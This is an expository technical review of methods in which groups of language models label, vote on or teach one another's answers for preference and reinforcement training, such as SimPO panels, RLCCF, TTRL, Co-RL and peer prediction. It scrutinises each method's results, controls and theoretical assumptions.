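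SimPO also treats wrong labels differently. At DPO's first step, right and wrong labels carry the same weight. Under SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, suppose the model gives the better answer an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and the worse answer −1.5. With the correct label, $m$ is 2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, and the update is multiplied by $\sigma(-1.4) = 0.20$. With the labels flipped, $m$ is −3.4 and the factor is 0.97. So if the panel overrules a model that was right, the wrong label gets almost five times the weight of a correct one from the first step.

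SimPO beat DPO on chat benchmarks, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests. SimPO also needs no reference model, which saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide warns that a model trained without a reference can drift or collapse more easily. Meng and colleagues measured little drift in their runs and attributed this to a small learning rate and varied training data.

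### Results by round

The averages over the 15 benchmarks change most in the first step and less in later ones. Hernandez and colleagues also ran a version in which each model wrote only one answer per question.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *15 answers per model* | | | | |
| Mistral | 47.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna | 48.0 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
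| *One answer per model* | | | | |
| Mistral | 47.7 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Vicuna | 48.0 | 50.1 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

Hernandez and colleagues say that progress seems to level off after the third round, but some of the flattening may come from an arithmetic error. With 15 answers per model, the individual benchmark scores for round three average 57.2, 57.7 and 59.3, about a point above the printed averages. The printed averages for the earlier rounds match the individual scores. By the recalculated averages, scores rose 1.6 to 2.0 points in the third round, about as much as in the second.

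The choice of benchmarks inflates the method's measured gains. For four of the 15 (AI2D, ScienceQA, ChartQA and TextVQA), the models' training data included the benchmark's own training set. The panel never used the reference answers in its own training, but it may have trained on very similar questions. Over three rounds, the three models gained an average of 15 points on these four benchmarks and 8 points on the other 11, which is still a substantial improvement.

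The comparison with self-feedback is much weaker evidence. After one round, the panel's Vicuna model scored 68.7 on MMBench and 67.9 on SEED-Bench, two general tests of image understanding. A self-rewarding version of the same type of model scored 64.5 and 60.0. But the panel's model trained on 300,000 pairs, compared with 17,000 for the self-rewarding model. The starting scores also differ, since the untrained model has 58.6 on SEED-Bench in the comparison table, while the panel's Vicuna starts at 65.8 in the table of results by round. The panel's model therefore gained 2.1 points on that test from its own starting score, rather than the 9.3 points implied by the comparison table.

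### What the controls separate

The second half of the table shows that first-round gains were 2.1 to 2.7 points with one answer per model and 5.1 to 6.9 points with 15. More than half of the first-round gain with 15 answers therefore depended on the extra samples, which a model can also generate alone. The experiment lacks a control in which a single model writes 45 answers, scores them itself and trains on the same number of pairs.

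Hernandez and colleagues came closest with a version in which Vicuna wrote all the answers and the full panel judged them. This version did worse than the mixed panel, which suggests that variety among the writers helps. However, in this comparison and the next two, the panels only picked the best answer at test time, and no model was trained.

Stopping models from scoring their own answers made almost no difference. With three judges and no names on the answers, a model's preference for its own writing has little effect. Replacing the judges with larger models, of 34 and 40 billion parameters, raised the scores, so the original judges had evidently failed to recognise some of the better answers.

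How the scores were combined mattered less. A rule that accounted for how much the judges disagreed did best, a plain average came close behind, and taking the lowest of the three scores did slightly worse. Hernandez and colleagues kept the average because it is simple. None of these rules can catch a mistake that all three judges make. Scoring answers one at a time also beat scoring them together, partly because a prompt with 45 answers was too long for the judges to follow.

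Two further controls did involve training. In one, the models learned to imitate the panel's best answers and never saw the rejected ones. On average this worked as well as SimPO, and with one answer per model it worked better. It did not reduce hallucinations or improve performance on the tasks that depend most on vision, and Hernandez and colleagues think the rejected answers help with both. But the panel raised the average score mainly by supplying good answers to copy, which they describe as close to distillation.

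The other control trained Vicuna on the 900,000 reference answers to the same questions. It scored 54.0, which Hernandez and colleagues compare with 57.0 for the panel's version. The results table lists 56.7 for that version, and its individual scores average 57.7, so the lead is about three or four points. It is impressive that a panel with no reference answers did better than training on them. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to short, noisy reference answers, but the training method also differed, since the panel's version used SimPO and the control used imitation. Reference answers alone still raised the model from 48.0 to 54.0, about two thirds of the improvement, without any peers.

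### Better judgement, or knowledge from a better member?

Hernandez and colleagues added a fourth model to the panel and varied how much it had seen of the data that teaches a model to read text in images, from none to all of it. They then ran the usual rounds. The model that started with almost no reading skill learned to read from the others. It also improved on general knowledge, maths and science, where questions often contain text.

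This is evidence, as they say, that peers can teach a new ability. But on reading tasks the other three models are teachers, since the correct answers and most of the informative scores must come from them. The experiment shows that a panel can pass on a skill without anyone identifying which members have it, as long as most of the judges do. It doesn't show that models of equal skill can improve one another.

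The same kind of transfer could be behind the main results, because the three original models had similar averages but different strengths. On ScienceQA, for example, Llama-3 started at 71.2 and Mistral at 58.0. As a rough estimate, transfer alone could raise every model to the best starting score on each benchmark. Each would then average 50.5, two to three points above where it began. All three models exceeded that average in the first round.

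Copying the strongest member on each benchmark therefore doesn't fully explain the gain. The calculation probably understates transfer, since two models with the same score on a test can get different questions right. The rest of the gain could come from picking the best of many samples, or from practice with the kinds of questions in the benchmarks.

### Gains from a labeller stronger than the teacher

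This problem is older than peer methods. By early 2024, developers were training many open chat models first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4. The second step often raised win rates by more than ten points, so the feedback seemed to explain the improvement.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the preference step also brought in a stronger model. When they skipped that step and trained base models to imitate GPT-4's answers from the start, the models matched or beat those that went through both steps. Adding GPT-4's preferences after training on its answers improved the models little or not at all. They got similar results with Claude in place of GPT-4. The tests also favoured feedback, because the same model with the same instructions labelled the training pairs and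 judged the final answers.

Sharma and colleagues explained this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which could make even a rare good answer likely. But the student must first produce that answer so that somebody can label it. In the toy problem it almost never does, so imitating the teacher works better. They add that preference training could work better than imitation if the student's samples included answers better than the teacher's.

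Even in a pool of true peers, with no GPT-4 to supply the missing answers, a weaker member can improve just by imitating a stronger one. This could happen if one member's answers are typically at the 40th percentile and another's are at the 60th. A control experiment would fine-tune each model on the best member's answers and compare the results with those from preference tuning. SPARTA's experiments did not include this control.

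An experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the source of the answers matters less than one might expect. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on GPT-4's preferences, then swapped the two models' training data. Llama scored 45.0 with pairs built from its own answers and 47.6 with Mistral's. Mistral scored 71.1 with its own and 68.5 with Llama's. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so neither difference is clear. If Llama had been held back by a lack of answers from a much better model, it should have gained more. However, every pair also contained an answer from the original teacher, so the swap changed only one answer in each pair.

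### A group of larger models labels for one

*Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMs* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes Mixture of Agents Alignment, which uses a group of models in both stages of training. In the first stage, four models each draft an answer to every prompt, a fifth combines the drafts into one, and the target model learns to imitate the result. In the second, the target model writes five answers of its own. Three models compare them two at a time, in both orders, and one of the three combines the verdicts. The best and worst answers form a pair for DPO.

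The main model trained was Llama-3.1-8B. Imitating the group's answers raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, from 22.3% to 43.8%, and DPO then raised it to 57.2%. But the group's models had 27 to 141 billion parameters, so they were teachers rather than peers, and about three fifths of the gain came from copying their text.

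The second stage is more useful for evaluating panels because it changed the labeller while keeping the kind and number of the target's own answers the same. SPARTA's comparison of varied and identical pools did not keep them the same.

| Labeller | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 43.77 | 8.33 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.35 | 8.36 | 45.1 |
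| Qwen2-72B | 55.80 | 8.31 | 43.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 56.81 | 8.31 | 48.8 |
| Those three together | 57.23 | 8.58 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.05 | 8.76 | 44.1 |
| ArmoRM (8B reward model) | 57.79 | 8.56 | 42.3 |

Each of these labellers gave a large improvement. The group beat its best member, Gemma, by 0.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, lost to it by 0.5 on Arena-Hard, and led on MT-Bench. That is a small gain for using three judges and an extra step to combine them. But with a group, nobody needs to know in advance which member is the best judge. Here that would have been hard to guess, because Gemma was the smallest of the three and had the lowest score on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers.

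The group helped more by writing answers than by scoring them. Training the target to imitate a randomly chosen answer from the five models gave 25.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and training it on all five sets of answers gave 27.2%. Using the best of the five, as picked by a reward model, gave 35.6%, compared with 43.8% for combined drafts. Variety alone did little here, and the benefit came from selecting among the drafts or rewriting them.

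Wang and colleagues also ran a small version that is close to a peer experiment. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote the drafts, Gemma combined them, and Gemma then trained on the result. Gemma was the strongest of the three by a wide margin, so it had no better model to copy. Its win rate rose from 48.5% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 40.6% to 44.0% on Arena-Hard.

This is good evidence that a model can improve without a stronger teacher, but it doesn't show that the weaker models' drafts were necessary. Gemma might have done as well by combining three drafts of its own, and the paper includes no such control. The smaller gain is also uncertain, because the paper's main table lists untrained Gemma at 42.0% on Arena-Hard. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B is listed at 19.5% in one table and 28.0% in another.

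Chat scores improved, but results on other tests were mixed. Llama's score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 66.7% to 57.9% after imitation and to 53.5% after DPO. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 22.7% to 34.3%. Wang and colleagues say that reasoning declined slightly and then recovered during the DPO stage. This matches the average of their four tests, but the programming score kept falling during DPO.

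### Changing the annotator

Another experiment changes the annotator in a repeated training loop. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization. The theory behind that method treats preference training as a game between two models, where the goal is a model that no rival beats more than half the time. The practical version is close to repeated DPO. The student writes five answers to each prompt, a teacher supplies a sixth, and an annotator rates all six from 0 to 6. The student then trains on pairs with a large enough gap in ratings, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.

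With GPT-4o as teacher and annotator, three rounds raised Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral-7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. Tsai and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o as annotator with a larger open model from the student's own family. Llama-3.1-70B preserved 62% of the Llama gain, and Mistral Large preserved 82% of the Mistral gain. So the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings, although both replacements were still many times larger than the students. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so GPT-4o may still have written them.

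They tested the value of that text directly in a separate set of Llama runs. The length-adjusted win rate was 43.9% with GPT-4o's answers among the candidates and 37.0% without them, which was still 5.3 points above the untrained model. By this measure, more than half of the gain came from including GPT-4o's answers, and the rest came from its ratings of the student's own answers. But the raw win rates were nearly the same, at 41.8% with GPT-4o's answers and 40.9% without. The model trained with GPT-4o's answers also wrote answers twice as long, and Tsai and colleagues had not checked that the length adjustment works for answers of that size.

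Extra samples made no visible difference in this study. One answer per prompt gave 44.9%, and seven gave 44.2%. Panel-of-Peers gained a lot from extra samples, possibly because a pool of peers has to find good answers among its own samples. In this study, the teacher, GPT-4o, supplies a good answer to every prompt, so the student doesn't have to find one by luck.

A teacher's advantage can also disappear quickly. In the first round, GPT-4o rated its own answers at 4.9 on average and Llama's at 3.3. By the second round the two averages were equal, and in the third Llama's was slightly higher. A rule that always marked the teacher's answer as better did 8.7 points worse than choosing the better answer by its rating.

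GPT-4o was the teacher, annotator, opponent and final judge in the main runs, so some of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a measured bias of about 24% in favour of a student when the same model generates its training data and judges it, and 3–9% when the generator and judge are different models from the same family. They ran each configuration once, in 2024, and did not include Sharma and colleagues' control, in which the student simply imitates the teacher.

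### Learning from weaker models

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether weaker models can improve a stronger one, which would be impossible if feedback only helped a model copy a better one. It used three small teachers (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) and one large student, Llama-2-70B. The teachers first learned from human-approved answers to half of the prompts. They then answered the other half, and the student learned from those answers.

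In each later round, the student's chosen answer is the teachers' answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and each teacher's chosen answer comes from the student. For each model, the rejected answer comes from a copy of that model trained on bad answers. The method decides which answer is better by its source, without any model scoring the answers. The standard for what counts as better comes from the human labels used to train the good and bad versions.

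Both sides improved. On a reward model's scale for helpfulness and harmlessness, the student's average rose from 49.4 after the initial imitation to 67.9 after three rounds, while self-rewarding peaked at 56.6. On prompts about helpfulness, human raters also preferred the new method's answers in 80% of comparisons and the self-rewarding model's in 11%. Part of that lead must come from the purpose-built bad answers, which self-rewarding lacked.

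The more informative comparison kept the bad answers but replaced the teachers' good answers with the student's own. The student then got worse from the second round onwards. Freezing the teachers after their initial training also hurt the student's performance, and with one teacher instead of three, the student began to decline after the second round. This is some of the best evidence that other models add something a model can't get from its own answers, even when none of them is clearly better. Calling the teachers "weaker" is imprecise, because although they were about a tenth of the student's size, Llama-3-8B is from a newer generation than Llama-2-70B and may have been better in some respects.

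Weaker models can also act purely as labellers. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a small model learned from human-labelled preferences and then labelled new pairs for a larger one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which builds on that work, describes the small model's labels as sometimes matching or surpassing human ones. Sharma and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't mean that a labeller must be stronger than its student. However, this labeller had learned from human judgements, which an untrained peer has not.

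The quality of the labels still limits how much training can help. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reported that DPO worked well with reliable feedback, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. With unreliable feedback, a weak penalty let the model learn the labellers' mistakes and a strong one stopped it learning much, so DPO helped only in a narrow range between the two. SimPO has no such penalty, so a panel that uses it depends more on accurate scores and a low learning rate. Hernandez and colleagues used a learning rate three times that of their earlier supervised training, and their models' average scores still rose in every round.

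## Models vote on the answer and are rewarded for agreeing

When a question has a short final answer, a pool of models can vote on it instead of scoring each other's solutions. No model has to read another's work, so length and style can't sway the result. But the reward measures only agreement, and the models can agree on a wrong answer.

### From votes to rewards

RLCCF (reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback) is the method in which Yuan and colleagues count the answers of four models together. The models come from different developers: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each writes 16 solutions to a problem, which makes 64 votes. A model's votes count for more if its answers agree with one another. Its self-consistency, $SC_n$, is the share of its answers that fall on its most common one, and the pseudo-label is

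$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\ \big[SC_1\,v_1(a) + SC_2\,v_2(a) + \dots + SC_N\,v_N(a)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, and $v_n(a)$ is the number of model $n$'s solutions that end in the answer $a$. GRPO then trains each model on its own 16 solutions, rewarding those whose answer matches the pseudo-label.

For example, in a smaller pool, two models might each write four solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 15. Model A answers 12 all four times, so its self-consistency is 1. Model B answers 15 three times and 12 once, so its self-consistency is 0.75. The answer 12 gets 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 = 4.75, and 15 gets 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label.

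All of A's solutions earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and A learns nothing. B's rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so its one wrong solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of its three right ones gets −0.58. Training therefore pushes B towards A's mistake and away from the correct answer, which B gave three times out of four.

A plain count would also pick 12 here, by five votes to three, but the weights can overturn a majority. A more consistent model casts more votes for its most common answer, and each of those votes weighs more, so its support for that answer grows with the square of its self-consistency. Suppose three of four models each give the right answer in 8 of their 16 solutions and spread the rest across different wrong answers, while the fourth gives the same wrong answer 16 times. The right answer wins a plain count by 24 to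 16 but loses the weighted count by 12 to 16.

Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that self-consistency correlates with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at 0.89 to 0.99. But they calculated these correlations separately for each model, whereas the weighted vote depends on the more consistent model being more likely to be right when two models disagree on a problem. The weights did help, raising the four models' average scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points over an unweighted vote.

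### One model voting alone

The main comparison for RLCCF is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a self-voting method introduced by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). A single model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those solutions.

A model can learn from its own majority answer because the majority is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers and the model gets it right 55% of the time. The majority of 15 attempts is then right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 63 about 79%. If the model gets it right only 45% of the time, extra attempts make the label worse. The majority of 15 is then right about 35% of the time, and the majority of 63 about 21%. Voting usually works better than this on real problems, because the wrong attempts are split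 among several answers and the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

A vote over a limited number of attempts is therefore more reliable for some prompts than for others. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods of training on noisy labels for not adjusting to this difference.

Self-voting can produce large gains. On MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 60.5% to 80.5% and Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7%. Trained models became more accurate than their own original majority vote, since the votes improve as the model does. But Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions, though without the answers.

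Yuan and colleagues trained on 700 other problems. Self-voting raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 from 60.0% to 73.1%, but Llama's only from 48.9% to 50.3%. They also made three passes through the data, while Zuo and colleagues made ten, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses the model's self-certainty as the reward instead of votes. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, averaged over the solution. A solution with confident predictions throughout scores well, whatever its final answer. EMPO, another self-feedback method, rewards a model for giving less varied answers.

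### How much the other models add

Yuan and colleagues trained the four models with each method and tested them on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, all sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the result of a majority vote over all four models' answers.

| | Untrained | Intuitor | EMPO | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
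| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 39.40 | 40.52 | 40.31 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 33.35 | 35.70 | 36.96 | 38.48 |
| InternLM3-8B | 34.51 | 28.89 | 39.11 | 39.65 | 39.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.68 | 2.23 | 25.09 | 24.00 | 25.51 |
| Group vote | 48.70 | 44.85 | 49.09 | 48.06 | 50.90 |

The paper's headline result is that RLCCF achieves a 16.72% relative gain over the untrained models, which is an average gain of 5.3 percentage points. TTRL, which uses self-voting without any peers, gains 4.5 points, or about five sixths as much.

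RLCCF's lead over TTRL is 0.29 points for Qwen, 1.52 for GLM, 0.15 for InternLM3 and 1.51 for Llama. EMPO did better than TTRL on Qwen and Llama, and RLCCF leads it there by only 0.08 and 0.42 points. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, so only the lead for GLM looks large enough to take seriously. The lead also depends on weighting the votes. With a plain count, the pool's average is just 0.2 points above TTRL's, and Qwen and InternLM3 fall below TTRL.

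The pool compares more favourably on computation. Both methods use 64 votes per pseudo-label, but four models training alone must write 64 solutions each, or 256 in total, while the pool writes 64 altogether. RLCCF gives slightly better results with a quarter of the sampling if all four models are wanted, but someone who wants only one must still train the other three.

These results don't seem to come from stronger models teaching weaker ones. Llama started as by far the weakest model and had the most to learn from the others, yet it gained only 1.8 points, the least of the four. Yuan and colleagues did find such teaching in a separate experiment, where a maths specialist and a coding specialist trained together on a mix of the two subjects and improved across both.

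They emphasize the group vote most, which rose from 48.70 to 50.90 with RLCCF and fell slightly with TTRL. If self-voting makes each model more confident in its own mistakes, the models could improve separately yet vote worse together, so this result would be a real advantage for joint training. But the test sets are small. Five more correct answers out of 83 on AMC and one more out of 30 on AIME account for 2.3 of the 2.8 points that separate RLCCF from TTRL.

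A vote among the untrained models also scores at least eight points higher than any single trained model. The comparison is uneven because the vote uses many solutions per problem, while the individual scores measure single attempts. Still, anyone who can run all four models gets more from letting them vote than from training them.

Training with Intuitor lowered Llama's average from 23.68 to 2.23 and InternLM3's OlympiadBench score from 31.12 to 6.67, even though Yuan and colleagues reported the best checkpoint. Yang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with Intuitor, and its average on seven benchmarks barely changed, from 44.7 to 44.8. The collapse evidently depends on the training setup, so RLCCF's reported 39% advantage over Intuitor is weak evidence about the value of peers.

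### The argument that averaging removes bias

Yuan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better labels from a pool. They represent the $k$-th answer of model $n$ as a point $X_{n,k}$ in a numerical space and assume that a model's answers follow a normal distribution, centred on the true answer $GT$ plus a bias $\epsilon_n$ peculiar to that model:

$$X_{n,k} \sim \mathcal{N}(GT + \epsilon_n,\ \sigma_n^2).$$

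The average over all the answers then has the expected value

$$GT + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\epsilon_n.$$

Yuan and colleagues' key assumption is that the biases $\epsilon_n$ are independent and have a mean of zero. If so, the biases increasingly cancel as more models join, and the average approaches the truth. They consider the assumption reasonable because their models come from different developers and have different designs and training data.

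The premise ignores shared errors. Suppose each bias has a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $d_n$ that is independent. Averaging shrinks the independent parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average approaches $GT + c$ as more models vote. Models that learned from much of the same text could easily share a bias, and Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found clearly correlated errors even between models from different developers. Even if the biases were fully independent, averaging only four models would halve the typical bias rather than remove it.

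Voting also differs from averaging. If one model answers 12 and another 15, the average is 13.5, but a vote can only return 12 or 15. When models disagree, their pooled answers form separate clusters, and the vote picks the largest, which can be far from the average. The proof treats the pooled answers as a single bell curve with its peak at the mean, but they don't have that shape when models disagree, which is when the vote matters.

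A better argument for voting is that a maths problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make independent mistakes will rarely make the same one. The right answer can then win even if most models miss it. This argument doesn't require averaging, but it still requires the mistakes to be independent.

### Two models that label for each other

In Co-RL, a model's pseudo-label comes entirely from another model's majority vote. Yang and colleagues work out when this should beat self-voting. They simplify each problem to two options, right and wrong, and let $p$ be the chance that a model's solution is right. Under self-voting, a model moves towards always being right if $p > 1/2$ and towards always being wrong if $p < 1/2$. When models A and B label for each other, both end up right if $p_A + p_B > 1$ and both end up wrong if $p_A + p_B < 1$.

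In the paper's example, two models, A and B, have complementary strengths. On half of the problems, A is right 90% of the time and B 20%, and on the other half the reverse holds. Under self-voting, each model becomes always right on the half it is good at and always wrong on the other, so both finish at 50%. Under Co-RL, the two models' probabilities of being right sum to 1.1 on every problem, and both models reach 100%.

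But the result is symmetric: a confident peer can correct a model's mistakes or, if the peer is wrong, replace the model's correct answers with wrong ones. If the figures drop to 80% and 10%, self-voting still takes each model to 50%, while the sum for Co-RL is 0.9 and both models end up at zero. The theory therefore favours peers only if the model that is right about a problem tends to be more confident than the one that is wrong. RLCCF's weights rely on the same condition.

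Real problems have more than one wrong answer, so the thresholds will usually be lower than in this model. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the condition often holds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems using labels from several sources and tested it on seven benchmarks in maths, code and science.

| Source of labels for Qwen2.5-7B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50.4 |
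| Its own votes (TTRL) | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as a one-way labeller | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, training alongside it | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training alongside it | 58.2 |
| Correct answers | 57.9 |

Both of the other models started out weaker than Qwen2.5-7B, with the smaller Qwen averaging 42.1 and Llama 44.7, but their votes made better labels than its own. This is good evidence that the gain came from having a different model and didn't require a stronger one. Llama was the more useful partner, and across the study's runs, pairs that agreed less often gained more over self-voting.

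The size of the advantage is less certain. RENT, a self-feedback method that rewards confident predictions, reached 56.7 on the same model, which cuts the lead from 3.3 points to 1.5. It is also odd that votes from a weaker model beat correct answers. In a further version of Co-RL, which scored 58.3, training with correct answers gave better results on all three maths benchmarks. Training with votes scored higher overall mainly because of GPQA, where it reached 31.3 and training with correct answers reached 24.2. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25.

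That further version, Co-RL+, also gives one of the two models questions rephrased by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 49.8 over four models, compared with 47.9 for TTRL. Since a pair takes twice as much training as a single model, Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and allowed the same number of attempts at test time. Co-RL still did better. These leads would be much larger late in training, when self-voting broke down.

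Liu ran a simpler test that also separates the effect of peers' votes from that of a model's own. The target model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school maths problems, then was trained to imitate up to two per problem whose answer matched a label. The label was the majority answer of three other models, the target's own majority answer, or the answer key.

The target model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved its accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points with the other models' labels, 1.5 with its own and 5.5 with correct answers. But two of the three other models had 7 billion parameters, so they were closer to teachers than peers. When Liu used Qwen2.5-7B as the target with the same three labellers, their labels no longer produced a larger gain than its own. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points with the other models' labels, 9.0 with its own and 10.5 with correct answers.

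Liu attributes this to the larger model's votes already being reliable, and writes that the other models' labels match or beat self-voting on every benchmark at this size. But the results show self-voting slightly ahead on two of the three benchmarks. Each condition had only one training run, so the fair reading is a tie. The idea that stronger models give better labels explains this pattern at least as well as the idea that the models make independent errors, but independent errors better explain Yang and colleagues' result with weaker partners.

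### Rewarding honesty without knowing the answer

Economists studied a similar problem with human reviewers long before anyone trained language models this way. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, 2004) asked how a website could reward honest product reviews when nobody will ever establish a product's true quality. They warn that the obvious scheme of paying reviewers who agree with one another gives the wrong incentives.

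In their example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A buyer has a pleasant experience with a good product 85% of the time and with a bad one 45% of the time. An unpleasant experience makes the product more likely to be bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a pleasant one. If the site pays for agreement, a buyer who had an unpleasant experience therefore does better by falsely reporting a pleasant one.

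Peer prediction, their solution, pays each review according to how well it predicts the next one. The site treats the review as evidence and calculates the probability of each possible next report. After a review of "unpleasant", the next report is "pleasant" with probability 0.54, and after "pleasant" it is 0.71. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the site gave to the report that actually follows. For the buyer with the unpleasant experience, the expected payment for honesty is

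$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69,$$

and for lying it is

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75.$$

Reviewers now earn more by being honest, and adding a constant can make all the payments positive. If everyone else is honest, each reviewer's best choice is to be honest too, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium.

Another equilibrium is for every reviewer to write "pleasant" regardless of experience. The next report is then certain to be "pleasant", so a reviewer who writes the same gets ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with −0.62 for writing "unpleasant", and nobody has a reason to deviate. The reviews carry no information, yet everyone earns more than under honest reporting, where the average payment is −0.63.

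Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that honesty typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest reward. They modify the scheme so that it is for reports with two possible values, but this doesn't solve the problem in general. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes designed without knowledge of the underlying probabilities, honesty can never earn a strictly higher reward than certain agreed codes, in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way and otherwise reports truthfully.

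The voting methods reward agreement directly, which is the scheme Miller and colleagues warned against. In Co-RL, two models that answered 7 to every question would receive full rewards, and because every advantage would be zero, the rewards would not move them away from that answer. A language model doesn't plan its reports as a reviewer might, but training moves it towards answers that receive more reward.

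Even a perfect peer prediction scheme would reward honesty rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues assume that reviewers' experiences are independent given the product's true quality. If all the reviewers share a false impression, their honest reports will agree on it. Independence therefore matters as much here as in the argument about averaging.

### Scaling updates by how well an answer predicts the group's

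*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of predicting another's report. Three models answer a question one after another, in an order that changes with each pass through the data. Each model is given the earlier answers, so the last answer, $y_N$, can draw on all the others, and the method treats it as the group's combined answer.

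It then measures how much each earlier answer $y_i$ helps to predict the combined one. The measure is pointwise mutual information,

$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability according to the model that wrote $y_i$, and $x$ is the question. The score is positive if seeing $y_i$ makes the combined answer more likely. It sets the size of the model's update through the weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(-r_i/3)$, so a model that already agrees with the group changes little.

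In the algorithm as printed, only the last model trains on the combined answer. Each earlier model trains to reproduce its own answer, weighted by $\alpha_i$. An answer that raises the log-probability of the combined answer by 6 gets a weight of 0.12, while one that lowers it by 3 gets 0.73. Training therefore reinforces the answer that conflicts with the group six times as strongly as the one that supports it. Feng and colleagues say the larger update moves the model towards the group's decision, but nothing in the printed loss for the earlier models does that.

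Accuracy improved for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B), by an average of 2.2 points on the MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, 3.0 on simultaneous equations and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Training a model on its own answers with the same settings raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, and imitating solutions that matched a majority vote raised it by 0.5.

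These leads over self-feedback are clearer than RLCCF's, but both alternatives hardly improved on the untrained models and, unlike TTRL, neither used reinforcement learning. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the answers. Since the order changes, each model sometimes goes last and trains on an answer it wrote after reading the others'. That may explain the gain better than the weights do, and a run with equal weights would help test this.

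One model in the pool, Qwen, was also clearly the strongest. Before training, a majority vote of the three models scored 25.8% on the MATH-500 problems, while Qwen alone scored 32.6%. Qwen beat the vote on the other two test sets as well. Feng and colleagues count it as a success that the best trained model outperforms the original vote, but the same model already did so before training. Qwen also improved on all three sets, so copying the best member can't explain all of the gains. In another experiment, a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter Llama both improved when trained together.

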